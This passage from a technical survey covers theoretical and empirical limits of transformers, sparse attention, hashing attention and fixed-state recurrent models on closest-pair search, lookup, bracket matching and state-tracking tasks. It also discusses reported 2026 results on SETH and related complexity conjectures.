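If a document has a partner, meaning another document with which it shares no keywords, its output is at least $1/(n+1)$. Otherwise, its output is at most $\ell/n^2$. For 1,000 documents and 30 keywords, these limits are about 0.001 and 0.00003, so the final network can separate the two cases. In the dinner example, the output is 1.03 at "Ann stays away" and "Ben comes" and 0.10 at the other two. A document never counts as its own partner, because it shares all its keywords with itself.

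The threshold versions need one more dimension, for a total of $\ell + 1$. To test whether some pair has similarity at most $t$, the first network scales every document to length one, so that the dot product equals the similarity. The extra coordinate is 1 for documents and $t+1$ for the reference token, which therefore gets the same weight as a document with similarity exactly $t$. Pairs at or below $t$ get at least as much weight as the reference, and pairs above it get much less. Two similarities can differ by far less than 1, so the factor $3\ln n$ must also grow with a power of $\ell$, which the published proof omits.

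To find the most similar pair, the head reverses the sign of the scores. The printed proof has a gap here, because every document has similarity 1 with itself and the head would therefore always report a pair. The gap could be closed with a mask that stops each document from attending to itself, or with a penalty at the document's own address, as in the construction of Bhattamishra and colleagues.

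Alman and Yu also give the head one ready-made vector per document. A language model that reads ordinary text would need earlier layers to combine each document's words into one vector, and the proof doesn't show that training would find these weights.

### After the refutation of SETH

In late October 2026, first OpenAI and then Anthropic released proofs that SETH is false. As the blog Computational Complexity explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves $k$-SAT for any fixed $k$ in time

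$$2^{O\left(N \log\log N/\sqrt{\log N}\right)}$$

times a polynomial in the size of the puzzle. The exponent grows more slowly than $N$, so it eventually falls below $(1-\varepsilon)N$ for any $\varepsilon < 1$. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation of the related Exponential Time Hypothesis, which also disproves SETH.

SETH is false, so it no longer supports Alman and Yu's lower bounds, but they do follow from the *Orthogonal Vectors conjecture*. This states that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $c$ for which solving Orthogonal Vectors on vectors of length $c\log n$ takes longer than $n^{2-\varepsilon}$. SETH implies this conjecture, but nobody has shown the reverse, so the conjecture may still be true. Chukhin's *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (November 2026) describes it as open and notes that the new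 $k$-SAT algorithms are not known to speed up Orthogonal Vectors.

The case for the conjecture is nevertheless weaker now, because similar conjectures have been refuted. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gave an algorithm that decides in time $n^{1.9992}$ whether three of $n$ integers add up to zero, a problem that many researchers had expected to need time close to $n^2$. In November, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted another conjecture, which had supported the view that Orthogonal Vectors is hard for longer vectors.

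Two results still give some support to the claim that Orthogonal Vectors needs near-quadratic time. Chukhin proves, without any conjecture, that circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers need at least $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ gates to solve the problem when the vector length is a large enough power of $\log n$. The result doesn't cover neural networks, because they also add up many numbers, which such circuits cannot do efficiently. Guangyan Zhou derives a quadratic bound for similar vector lengths from a new hypothesis about puzzles whose rules get longer as the number of variables grows. The $k$-SAT algorithms do not refute this hypothesis, since their guarantees are for rules of fixed length. But it dates only from 2026, so there has been little time for anyone to try to refute it.

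Even if the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture were false, the faster algorithm might be useless at practical sizes. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's $k$-SAT algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. For a million numbers, going from $n^2$ to $n^{1.9992}$ saves only about 1 per cent, even with no extra overhead.

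### How far the time bound reaches

The bound applies to any algorithm whose total running time is truly sub-quadratic, including recurrent networks, sparse attention, hashing and ordinary computer programs.

The bound is also for the worst case, and many real collections are easier. Sorting finds exact duplicates in nearly linear time. With 10 keywords there are only 1,024 possible documents, so after removing duplicates a program needs at most 523,776 comparisons, even for a collection of a million documents. For vectors of length $c\log n$, Alman and Yu, as well as Chukhin, cite an algorithm with running time $n^{2-1/O(\log c)}$, which is truly sub-quadratic for each fixed $c$. The saving shrinks as $c$ grows, so this doesn't contradict the conjecture. Savings of a constant factor or a factor of $\log n$ are also possible.

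At the lengths that language models handle today, the time bound barely limits them. A model with 340 million weights does roughly 340 million multiplications per token, so it does about 34 trillion while reading 1,000 documents of 100 words each, if every word is one token. Comparing all 499,500 pairs of documents over 100 keywords takes only about 50 million multiplications. At this rate, the comparisons would need more arithmetic than the model does only if there were more than about 680 million documents.

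A model that reads the documents once also has to remember them, and the one-way argument gives a lower bound on the memory this takes. Suppose each of Alice's documents contains 11 of 20 keywords, so any two share at least two. Bob picks a possible document and appends a new one containing the 9 keywords it lacks. The new document shares no keywords with one of Alice's only if the document Bob picked is in her list. Bob can test all 167,960 possibilities from the same state and so recover the list. For 1,000 documents, the state therefore needs at least about 8,800 bits, far fewer than the 42 million bits in the fixed-state models. If such a model fails on 1,000 documents, neither running time nor memory is likely to be the reason.

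The theorem also stops applying if a sub-quadratic model writes out enough intermediate steps. Writing one token per pair of documents takes quadratic time in total. That is about half a million tokens for 1,000 documents, which is long but possible, and 500 billion for a million documents. A fixed-state model would still need to hold the documents in its state or retrieve them with a search tool.

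### Settling for an approximate match

Search systems often accept an item that is close to the query but not the closest, which lets them use hashing. Among $n$ documents, a hashing method that Andoni and Indyk published in 2008 takes about $n^{1/r^2}$ steps per query to find an item at most $r$ times as far away as the nearest one. Running one query for each document therefore takes about $n^{1+1/r^2}$ steps. For a million documents and $r = 2$, that is about 32 million steps, while checking every pair would take about 500 billion comparisons. For $r = 1.1$, the hashing method takes about 90 billion steps, and the saving disappears as $r$ approaches 1.

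Alman and Yu's proof uses a result from a 2020 paper by Chen about two lists of vectors of length $c\log n$. Distinguishing lists in which some pair shares at least $\alpha$ ones from lists in which every pair shares fewer than $\alpha - \log n$ is already as hard as Orthogonal Vectors. When all vectors have the same number of ones, this gap means that the smallest distances in the two cases, counted in differing entries, differ by a factor of at least about $1 + 1/c$. Hashing can be fast for a large $r$, but if the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture holds, no method is truly sub-quadratic for every $r$ above 1.

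The theorems also rule out large approximation factors for the most similar pair, but these factors apply to similarity, and a large ratio of similarities can correspond to a small ratio of distances. For unit vectors, similarities of 0.1 and 0.01 differ tenfold, but the corresponding distances, 1.34 and 1.41, differ by about 5 per cent.

Approximating attention runs into the same limit. A single head can solve Orthogonal Vectors, so computing its output exactly must take nearly quadratic time if the conjecture holds. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) shows that a truly sub-quadratic method for approximating attention with any nontrivial guarantee of accuracy would also find approximate closest pairs in truly sub-quadratic time, even for vectors whose dimension is proportional to $\log n$. The paper relies on SETH for the hardness of closest pairs, citing a 2018 theorem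 by Rubinstein, but Chen's result suggests that the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture could replace SETH. The limit concerns guarantees for all inputs, so a sparse-attention model that picks tokens by approximate nearest-neighbour search can still work well on ordinary text.

### Evidence from trained models

Alman and Yu report no experiments, and there appears to be no published test of a trained sub-quadratic model on the closest-pair task. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models without attention did worse than transformers on the one-query nearest-neighbour task, but did not repeat those experiments.

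They did test a simpler lookup, in which the model reads a string, then a position, and must return the symbol at that position. One-layer transformers of width 64 were nearly perfect within a few thousand training steps. LSTMs, Mamba, linear attention and two other recurrent designs, with up to six layers and a width or state size of up to 256, got worse on strings of more than 100 symbols. That result concerns memory and learning, not running time. A closest-pair test with 1,000 documents could likewise show whether training finds a way to compare documents, but the collection would be far too small to test the quadratic-time bound.

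## Does reading only a chosen subset of tokens avoid these limits?

Fixed-state models lose facts because they discard the text as they read it. *Top-k sparse attention* keeps a record of the text and saves computation by letting each token attend to only the $k$ earlier tokens that seem most relevant. Its memory grows with the text, so the Index argument doesn't limit how many facts it can look up. It can still have trouble when an answer depends on more tokens than it can attend to at once.

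### How the model chooses what to read

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the best-known version, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in September 2025 and describes it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Each layer works in two steps:

1. A small component called the *indexer* scores every earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$:
$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\max\!\left(0,\; q_{t,j}^\top k_s\right).$$
The queries $q_{t,j}$ and weights $w_{t,j}$ come from the current token and the key $k_s$ from the earlier one. These vectors are separate from those of the main attention.
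2. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and applies ordinary softmax attention to them. All heads share the same selection.

In a text of 131,072 tokens, each token therefore reads one in 64 of the earlier tokens. This is plenty for copying and lookup, because the n-gram copier, the induction head and pointer doubling each put nearly all their attention on one or a few tokens at a time. They still work if the indexer ranks those tokens among the top 2,048.

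A token is either selected or not, so gradients can't pass through this choice. DeepSeek instead trained the indexer to imitate the main attention. It started from a trained full-attention model, froze everything except the indexer, and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens.

### The indexer still takes quadratic time

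The indexer compares each token with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons still grows with the square of the text's length. These models are therefore not strictly sub-quadratic, so the time bound for finding the closest pair doesn't apply to them. They are faster because each comparison takes much less computation.

The published formulas in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* show how much work remains. This version scores blocks of 128 tokens by their best-matching token and reads the best 16 blocks, which again makes 2,048 tokens. With 64 query heads, 4 key–value heads and 128 numbers per head, the arithmetic for a text of $N$ tokens is

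$$\underbrace{16{,}384\,N^2}_{\text{full attention}} \qquad\text{against}\qquad \underbrace{512\,N^2}_{\text{indexer}} + \underbrace{67{,}108{,}864\,N}_{\text{reading the blocks}},$$

if the indexer's vectors also have 128 numbers. At 1,048,576 tokens this gives a 28.4-fold saving, the figure that MiniMax reports. The indexer then does 89 per cent of the remaining work. Because its cost also grows with $N^2$, the saving can never exceed 32-fold, however long the text. The measured speed-ups at this length were 14.2-fold for reading a prompt and 7.6-fold for writing.

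*IndexCache* (2026) reduces the indexer's computation by reusing one layer's selection in other layers. *AttentionIndex* (2026) avoids scoring every token by using an inverted file, a standard search-engine tool that groups similar keys so that a query searches only the most promising groups. It measures success by recall, the share of the true top $k$ that the faster search finds.

### Which laboratories use it

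Several leading open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) use top-k sparse attention, according to DeepSeek's two reports, *GLM-5* (2026) from Zhipu AI, MiniMax's paper and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Developer | Model | What each token selects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,048 single tokens |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5 | single tokens, by DeepSeek's method |
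| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 16 blocks of 128 tokens |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | vectors that each summarise several tokens |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | small blocks of tokens |

According to Tan and colleagues, MiniMax-M3 uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further than the others by not storing a separate key and value for every token. Some layers compress each short run of tokens into one entry and read only the most relevant entries. Others compress much longer runs and read all the entries. Every layer also keeps a window of recent tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, the cache is a tenth the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's. It still grows in proportion to the text, so the Index argument doesn't rule out exact recall. But copying depends on how well each entry preserves the tokens it replaces.

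Ding (2026), in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs*, adds newer models to the list, including DeepSeek-V4.1, Qwen4-Max, Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The laboratories' reports above don't cover these models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a large open model built instead on Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* show that every fourth layer uses full attention.

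### Losses in long-context tests

The most informative tests compare a full-attention model with a sparse version of the same model. The table shows results at about 128,000 tokens for MiniMax's 109-billion-parameter test model and for GLM-5 before its final stages of training.

| Test | Model | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding several hidden facts | MiniMax | 96.6 | 98.9 |
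| Following chains of variable assignments | MiniMax | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Answering questions | MiniMax | 47.8 | 46.8 |
| Finding the most frequent words | MiniMax | 46.4 | 45.0 |
| Ranking and using retrieved passages | MiniMax | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | MiniMax | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| SQuAD (facts from one passage) | GLM-5 | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| HotpotQA (facts from two passages) | GLM-5 | 66.3 | 63.0 |

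Sparse attention did as well or better at finding individual facts, but scored one to three points lower on most tests that combine information from several places. These differences are small and the reports give no error margins, so the pattern is suggestive at best. MiniMax acknowledges a remaining gap in long-context retrieval and suggests longer training, a larger selection or a better indexer to address it.

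Zhipu AI calls DeepSeek's method "lossless by construction" because the indexer can select any earlier token. However, the layer still ignores every token that the indexer doesn't select. In Zhipu AI's own experiment with a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the average score on RULER at 128,000 tokens fell from 79.2 to 71.4 when only the indexer had been trained. After the whole model had trained with sparse attention on 150 billion tokens, the score was only 0.35 points below the original. Most of the loss therefore occurred because the model had not yet adapted to reading fewer tokens.

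The number of tokens selected also matters. In *NOSA* (2025), a full-attention model scored 56.3 on recall at 32,000 tokens, and a version with sparse attention throughout scored 35.0. That version scored 56.6 when it used full attention to read the prompt and sparse attention only to generate the output, so the loss came from reading the prompt with sparse attention. Selecting more tokens removed the loss.

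*Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) tests how many tokens a model needs to read if the selection is perfect. Each token in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model could read only the $k$ tokens that full attention ranked highest, plus a few fixed and recent tokens. With $k = 512$, the model kept 98 per cent of its full-attention accuracy on RULER at 128,000 tokens. It could find a single fact even with $k = 16$. As $k$ shrank, accuracy fell first on finding common words and on harder tests whose filler text consists of similar facts.

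Questions that combine facts seem to need more tokens. In *Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* (2026), accuracy on multi-hop questions rose from 60.8 to 64.2 per cent as $k$, the number of tokens read, grew from 64 to 256. A method that samples tokens at random, and whose output matches full attention on average, scored 65.4 per cent with 64 samples. The paper suggests that relevant information may lie partly outside the top $k$. But the error margins are about four points, so this is weak evidence.

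Training with sparse attention doesn't seem to harm a model's ability to use full attention. In *DashAttention* (2026), models trained with sparse attention but tested with full attention did better in most settings than models trained with full attention.

### Computing an address and then reading it

Ding's paper gives a task that sparse attention can fail at even when a chain of selections could reach every token. The task is motivated by debugging a large program, where a model may first have to combine clues from many files to work out which function is at fault, and then read that function, so what it has to read depends on a computation over the whole text.

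The formal version, *Andreev's function*, has a table of $N$ random bits followed by about $N$ random address bits. The address bits form $\log_2 N$ blocks, and each block yields one digit of the address. The digit is 1 if the block contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Here is a table with eight entries:

| Address | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
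| Bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the three blocks are 10, 11 and 01, they contain one, two and one 1s. The address is 101 and the answer is 1. Changing any single bit in the blocks changes the address, so the model can't skip any of those bits.

Two layers of full attention are enough:

1. In the first layer, the last token gives equal weight to every token. Each address bit adds to a separate total for its block, so the average reveals how many ones each block contains. The network that follows the attention step works out which counts are odd.
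2. In the second layer, the last token uses the address as its query. Each table entry has its own address as its key, so softmax attention returns the right bit.

The network in the first step needs a width proportional to $N$, which would be impractical for long texts. A third layer reduces this width to the order of $\log N$.

A sparse layer can't add up all the address bits at once because each token reads only $k$ tokens. Several layers can instead combine the bits in a tree. In the first layer, some tokens each combine $k$ bits. In the next, other tokens each combine $k$ of those results, and so on. After $L$ layers, a token can depend on up to $k^L$ others. But the last layer has to do the lookup, so the other $L-1$ layers can compute an address from at most $k^{L-1}$ bits.

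### Why too few sparse layers do little better than guessing

The tree argument is a proof only if each token always reads the same positions. In real models the selection depends on the text, but Ding proves that this doesn't give tokens a better route.

The proof covers any network in which the score of an earlier token depends only on its own state and that of the current token. The scoring and updating rules can otherwise be arbitrary. Without the restriction to pairs, the selection could cheat by computing the answer from the whole text and then reading token 1 for "yes" or token 2 for "no". Suppose each state holds $B$ bits and each layer makes one selection. If the network answers correctly with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ on random inputs, then for some constant $C$

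$$\varepsilon^2 \;\le\; \frac{C \,\log N\,\log\log N}{N}\;\cdot\;(\log_2 N + B)\;\cdot\;\big(C\,(\log_2 N + k)\big)^{L-1}.$$

The proof has five steps:

1. Fix almost all the address bits at random and leave one free bit in each block. Every setting of the free bits then points to a different table entry, and together the settings cover the whole table.
2. A list of the network's answers for all these settings amounts to a guess at every entry of the table. By a counting argument like the one for Index, any description from which someone could reproduce this list needs at least about $2.9\,\varepsilon^2 N$ bits.
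3. Now look for a short description. Rank everything that a token in the first layer could select, from the highest possible score to the lowest. Most address bits are fixed, and about half of these have the value that gives their token its higher score. Each such token takes a place in the top $k$ for good. Once $k$ places are taken, nothing further down can get in, whatever the free bits are. The token's new state therefore depends on only about $k + \log N$ free bits.
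4. Repeat this for each layer up to the second-last, fixing more bits each time. Almost every state is then constant. The states that still vary number about $k^{L-1}$, ignoring constants and logarithms.
5. In the last layer, the final token can select only among the varying states and the $k$ best constant ones, because those $k$ always outrank the other constant states. A description of these states takes about $k^{L-1}B$ bits, so this must be at least of order $\varepsilon^2 N$, up to logarithms.

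If the number of layers $L$ is fixed, $B$ grows only as a power of $\log N$, and $k$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/(L-1)}$ by a factor of some power of $N$, the advantage over guessing shrinks to zero as the text gets longer. For example, a three-layer network that reads $N^{0.4}$ tokens at a time could reach all $N$ address bits, because $(N^{0.4})^3$ exceeds $N$, but it still does little better than guessing when the text is long.

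### What the bound means for deployed models

Deployed models have far more layers than the bound requires. MiniMax-M3, for example, has 57 sparse layers. A text of about 1,048,576 tokens contains a table of 524,288 entries and 19 address blocks of 27,594 bits each. With $k = 2{,}048$, two layers can combine $2{,}048^2$, or about 4.2 million, bits, and a third can do the lookup. Ding's construction therefore solves the task exactly with three sparse layers and states of only 19 bits.

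Even two layers are enough if each state holds 1,024 bits:

1. In the first layer, 512 tokens each collect 1,024 table entries, and 256 others each summarise up to 2,048 address bits.
2. In the second layer, the last token reads all 768 of them, so it has the whole table and can work out the address.

This needs only 64 numbers of 16 bits per token. MiniMax's test model has a width of 3,072.

Extending the bound to deeper networks would be very hard. Ding notes that a proof for four or more layers, with $k^2$ well above $N$, would solve a long-standing open problem about circuits. A proof might be easier for a model closer to real transformers, since the theorem allows arbitrary functions at each token. Reusing selections across layers also reduces the number of separate choices a network makes. But a 60-layer network that made a new selection only every four layers would still make 15, and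 three are enough here.

Ding reports no experiments, so it remains open whether trained sparse-attention models are worse than full-attention ones at this task. The small losses on word counting and multi-hop questions are consistent with such a weakness but don't establish it.

### Does sparse attention explain why open models lag?

Ding also suggests that sparse attention may help explain why open-weight models have fallen further behind closed ones. The paper cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that put the lag at about 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026. Ding estimates about 6 months in late 2026, but that figure covers only open models with sparse attention, so it is not directly comparable with the first two.

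The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that sparse attention caused the lag. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that the gap between open and closed models already seemed to be widening. At the time, it was the only major laboratory in Ding's table to have adopted sparse attention. DeepSeek attributed the widening gap to too little computing power for the later stages of training, weaker performance on agent tasks and the use of *full* attention, which makes training on long texts expensive. If DeepSeek is right, sparse attention could help open models catch up.

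Comparisons of nearly identical models also count against Ding's explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp differs in architecture from its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, only in its sparse attention. Users rated the two about equally in blind votes, and the sparse model scored four points higher on an independent long-context test. A change with so little measured effect is unlikely to explain a gap of months between open and closed models. However, these tests may include few tasks that require the model to combine information from the entire text before looking something up.

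Kimi K3 is ambiguous evidence for Ding's explanation. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it overtook the month-old GLM-5.2 and finished just behind the leading closed models on many benchmarks. It doesn't use top-k sparse attention, which fits the explanation. But it was also the largest open model at the time, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and most of its layers use linear attention, which has a fixed-size state. Ding also doesn't show that the closed models use full attention, since their developers rarely publish such details.

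### Finding tokens by hashing

Hashing can remove the indexer's quadratic cost. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast attention mechanisms*, analyse a design called Approximate Nearest Neighbor Attention:

1. Several hash functions turn each key into a code. Similar keys tend to get the same code.
2. For each code, the model stores the sum of the values whose keys have that code, and how many there are.
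3. A query gets a code in the same way, and the model returns the average of the values stored under it.
4. The model does this with several independent tables and combines the results, so that a key missed by one table has a good chance of turning up in another.

The method resembles the direct access attention of Dennis and colleagues, except that these tables grow with the text. If the search may also accept keys up to $c$ times as far away as the near ones, the running time grows roughly as $N^{1+3/c^2}$. With $c = 3$, this is $N^{4/3}$, or about 100 million steps for a million tokens instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors and the length of the vectors.

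Liu and colleagues prove that such a network can follow a chain of $k$ hops in a number of layers proportional to $\log k$, as full attention can, with a width that grows as any small power of the text length $N$. Sanford and colleagues proved that recurrent models and low-rank attention need more layers or much more memory on long texts. Each hop only requires a key that equals the query exactly, and a hash table finds exact matches quickly. The quadratic-time bound doesn't contradict this, because it concerns the hardest cases of finding the *closest* match. Liu and colleagues also prove that hashing transformers are at least as expressive as low-rank ones, since any low-rank transformer can be converted into a hashing one with a comparable width and a proportional number of layers.

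The experiments are very small. Hashing provides no useful training signal, so Liu and colleagues trained a softmax model and then converted it. In one task, the model had to decide, for each number in a list, whether adding another number from the list gives a multiple of 37. With 32 numbers and eight hash tables, a one-layer model made no errors. On a single induction-head lookup in strings of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet, the best two-layer model was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. A transformer needs only an ordinary induction head for that task, so the conversion loses accuracy even where the theory guarantees that a good hashing network exists.

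## Is there anything a fixed-size state does better?

In most of the tasks so far, the answer may depend on any part of the text, so a model that keeps the whole text has an advantage. Other tasks need only a small running summary, such as the score in a football match. A fixed-state model updates its summary with every token, whereas a transformer has to work out the score from its record of the whole match. Lookup with the key given first also needs only a small summary, and Mamba did as well on it as the best transformer.

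### Nested brackets

A string of brackets is well nested if every closing bracket matches the most recent bracket that is still open. For example, "([])()" is well nested and "([)]" is not. Someone checking a string from left to right has to remember only the brackets that are still open. With two types of bracket and at most two open at once, there are seven possible sequences of open brackets, plus an eighth state for a string that has already broken the rule. Three bits are therefore enough for a string of any length.

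Earlier work had shown that recurrent networks of constant size can do this check. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs a size that grows in proportion to the length $N$ of the string. In the proof, Alice holds the symbols at odd positions and Bob holds those at even positions:

1. As in the one-layer proof for function composition, Alice and Bob need to exchange only their own parts of each head's weighted average. For $H$ heads of $m$ dimensions and $p$-bit numbers, this takes $3m(p+\log N)H$ bits.
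2. In a row of pairs such as[](), Alice has all the opening brackets and Bob has all the closing ones. To check the string, they have to compare two lists of $N/2$ bracket types, which takes at least $N/2$ bits. Nesting to depth two raises the minimum to $N-1$.
3. Therefore $mH \ge (N-1)/\big(3(p+\log N)\big)$.

For a million brackets and 16-bit numbers, the heads together need about 9,300 dimensions. The argument doesn't apply to a recurrent model, because its state summarizes the text read so far, and that summary has to list at most two open brackets.

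In the experiments, a one-layer transformer of width 256 was nearly perfect on strings of up to 100 symbols but did poorly on longer ones. LSTMs and Mamba models of size 64 were nearly perfect up to 400. The bound doesn't explain the transformer's failure, since at that length it requires only about four dimensions with 32-bit numbers. A two-layer transformer of width 64 also did well, and earlier work had proved that two layers are enough. The advantage therefore holds only against one-layer transformers, which are not used as language models.

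The constant-size result covers networks such as LSTMs, whose updates can depend on the state in any way. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) shows that two state-space layers are also enough. The first layer counts the current depth, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The second has a slot for each depth, which holds the latest bracket opened there. Two-layer Mamba models trained on strings of up to 700 symbols, with eight types of bracket and a depth of up to ten, were almost perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400 symbols.

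### Following a value through many updates

*State tracking* means working out something's current state from a list of updates. Sarrof and colleagues tested Mamba on sequences of write, ignore and read instructions, each followed by a bit. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read", the next bit has to be 0. A recurrent model can overwrite its stored bit at each write, whereas a transformer has to pick out the latest write from many similar ones, so its attention must depend strongly on position. A one-layer Mamba made no errors after about 1,400 training steps, even when the gaps between writing and reading were longer than in training. In an earlier experiment by Bingbin Liu and others on the same data, transformers still made occasional mistakes after 10,000 steps.

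Updates are harder to follow when they rearrange what is already there. Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the third:

| Instruction | Position of the ball |
|---|---|
| Start | 3 |
| Swap cups 1 and 3 | 1 |
| Swap cups 3 and 5 | 1 |
| Swap cups 1 and 4 | 4 |

The same swaps in reverse order would leave the ball at position 5, so a model can't find the ball just by counting how often each swap occurs. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits are enough to store the current arrangement after any number of swaps. Programs that exchange the values of variables pose the same problem, and so do chess moves written as a starting and a finishing square.

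An older recurrent network can solve it with one layer. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that Mamba and its predecessor S4 cannot, with any fixed number of layers, if a widely held conjecture about circuits is true. Transformers have the same limit. To see why Mamba does too, write out its state in full:

$$h_t = \sum_{j \le t} (\alpha_{j+1}\,\alpha_{j+2}\cdots\alpha_t)\, w_j,$$

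where $w_j$ is what the layer wrote at token $j$. Every entry of the state has its own decay factor, so each product multiplies ordinary numbers, and their order makes no difference. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute all these products and sums in parallel. According to the conjecture, $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, no such circuit of reasonable size can compose rearrangements of five objects.

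Merrill and colleagues trained models on three kinds of update, each with 60 possible values, and measured how many layers each model needed to exceed 90 per cent accuracy. An older recurrent network needed only one layer at every sequence length. When the order of the updates mattered, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences, and transformers needed at least as many as the other two.

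The theorem does not rule out deep models. A transformer can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, much as in pointer doubling. About 17 such layers would cover 100,000 updates.

### Update rules that can flip and swap

Mamba has trouble even with *parity*, the task of deciding whether the number of ones in a string is odd. The answer flips with each 1, but Mamba's decay factors lie between 0 and 1, so during a long run of ones its state either settles towards one value or grows without limit. Once rounding makes successive states equal, the model can't distinguish odd counts from even ones.

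Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, solved this by also allowing factors between −1 and 0, which adds no computation. If each 1 multiplies the state by −1, the state's sign shows whether the switch is on or off. They trained models on strings of up to 40 bits and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), Mamba's best score rose from 0.000 to 1.000 with the change, while a transformer scored 0.022.

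Swaps require an update that mixes different entries of the state, which the delta rule does. With no new value to write, its update is

$$h_t = h_{t-1} - \beta\, k\,(k^\top h_{t-1}).$$

Ordinarily $\beta$ is at most 1, so the update can at most erase the state's component along $k$. With $\beta = 2$, it subtracts that component twice, which reverses its sign. In the cup example, the state is $(0,0,1,0,0)$, where the 1 marks the cup holding the ball. With $k = (1,0,-1,0,0)/\sqrt2$, the update swaps cups 1 and 3, and the state becomes $(1,0,0,0,0)$.

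When every update either swapped two objects or left them all in place, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range of $\beta$ learned the task fully. A five-layer DeltaNet with the old range hardly worked beyond its training length of 32 updates. Arbitrary rearrangements of five objects take up to four swaps each, and on these every model began failing to get whole sequences right before length 30.

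*DeltaProduct* (2025) addresses this by applying several delta-rule updates per token, which requires more computation. The problem remains hard for newer designs. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares models trained on 128 updates and tested on 512. Its own design beat Kimi Delta Attention by 21.8 points on rearrangements of three objects but by only 1.3 on rearrangements of five, where all models had low accuracy.

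The repair does little harm to ordinary language modelling. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that perplexity was slightly worse overall but better on code and mathematics. In the 340-million-parameter model, recall rose from 28.7 to 33.1 on SQuAD but fell from 11.8 to 6.6 on FDA.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests four kinds of update, with up to 64,000 changes in a sequence. The table shows how well models with recurrent layers, trained directly on the task, did on sequences longer than those they were trained on. It also shows how commercial Gemini, Claude and GPT models did without such training.

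| Kind of update | Example | Trained models with recurrent layers | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | Full success | Good |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | Full success | Good |
| Change a variable using its own value | x = x + 5 | Full success | Much worse on longer sequences |
| Exchange variables | x, y = y, x | Limited success | Near zero on the hardest problems |

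Transformers trained the same way failed on longer sequences, even for variables set once. They didn't learn to exchange variables even at the lengths they had trained on.

Recurrent models without negative factors also succeeded on the third kind of update. This is compatible with Grazzi and colleagues' proof that such models can't compute parity, because the proof assumes exact multiplication. The benchmark's researchers construct a Gated DeltaNet that solves a version of parity by exploiting rounding errors.

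### With and without written steps

These advantages seem to conflict with a theorem by Wen and colleagues, who proved that transformers with chain of thought can do anything that a small recurrent network can do. The difference is in the written steps. The transformer in their proof imitates the recurrent network as follows:

1. Its weights store one copy of the circuit that performs a recurrent update.
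2. It writes the output of each logic gate as a token.
3. To compute the next gate, it uses attention to look up that gate's inputs among the tokens it has already written.

If the circuit has $C$ gates, the transformer needs a number of parameters proportional to $C$ and writes $C+1$ tokens for every recurrent step. With 200 gates, following 1,000 swaps would take 201,000 tokens. A transformer could instead write the new order of the cups after each swap, using only 5,000 tokens. Gate-by-gate simulation would be impractically slow for a recurrent language model that does hundreds of millions of multiplications per token.

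The reverse simulation is impossible, because written steps don't enlarge a fixed state. For models whose size stays nearly constant as the text grows, the results are:

| Task | Transformer, direct answer | Fixed-state model, direct answer | Transformer, written steps | Fixed-state model, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up any item in a long text | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Compose rearrangements of five objects | No, if the conjecture holds | Yes, with a suitable update rule | Yes | Yes, with a suitable update rule |

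Each architecture can do something the other can't when both must answer directly, but only the transformer has such an advantage when both can write out intermediate steps. Those steps make the transformer's text longer and its KV cache larger.

### When limited memory teaches a better summary

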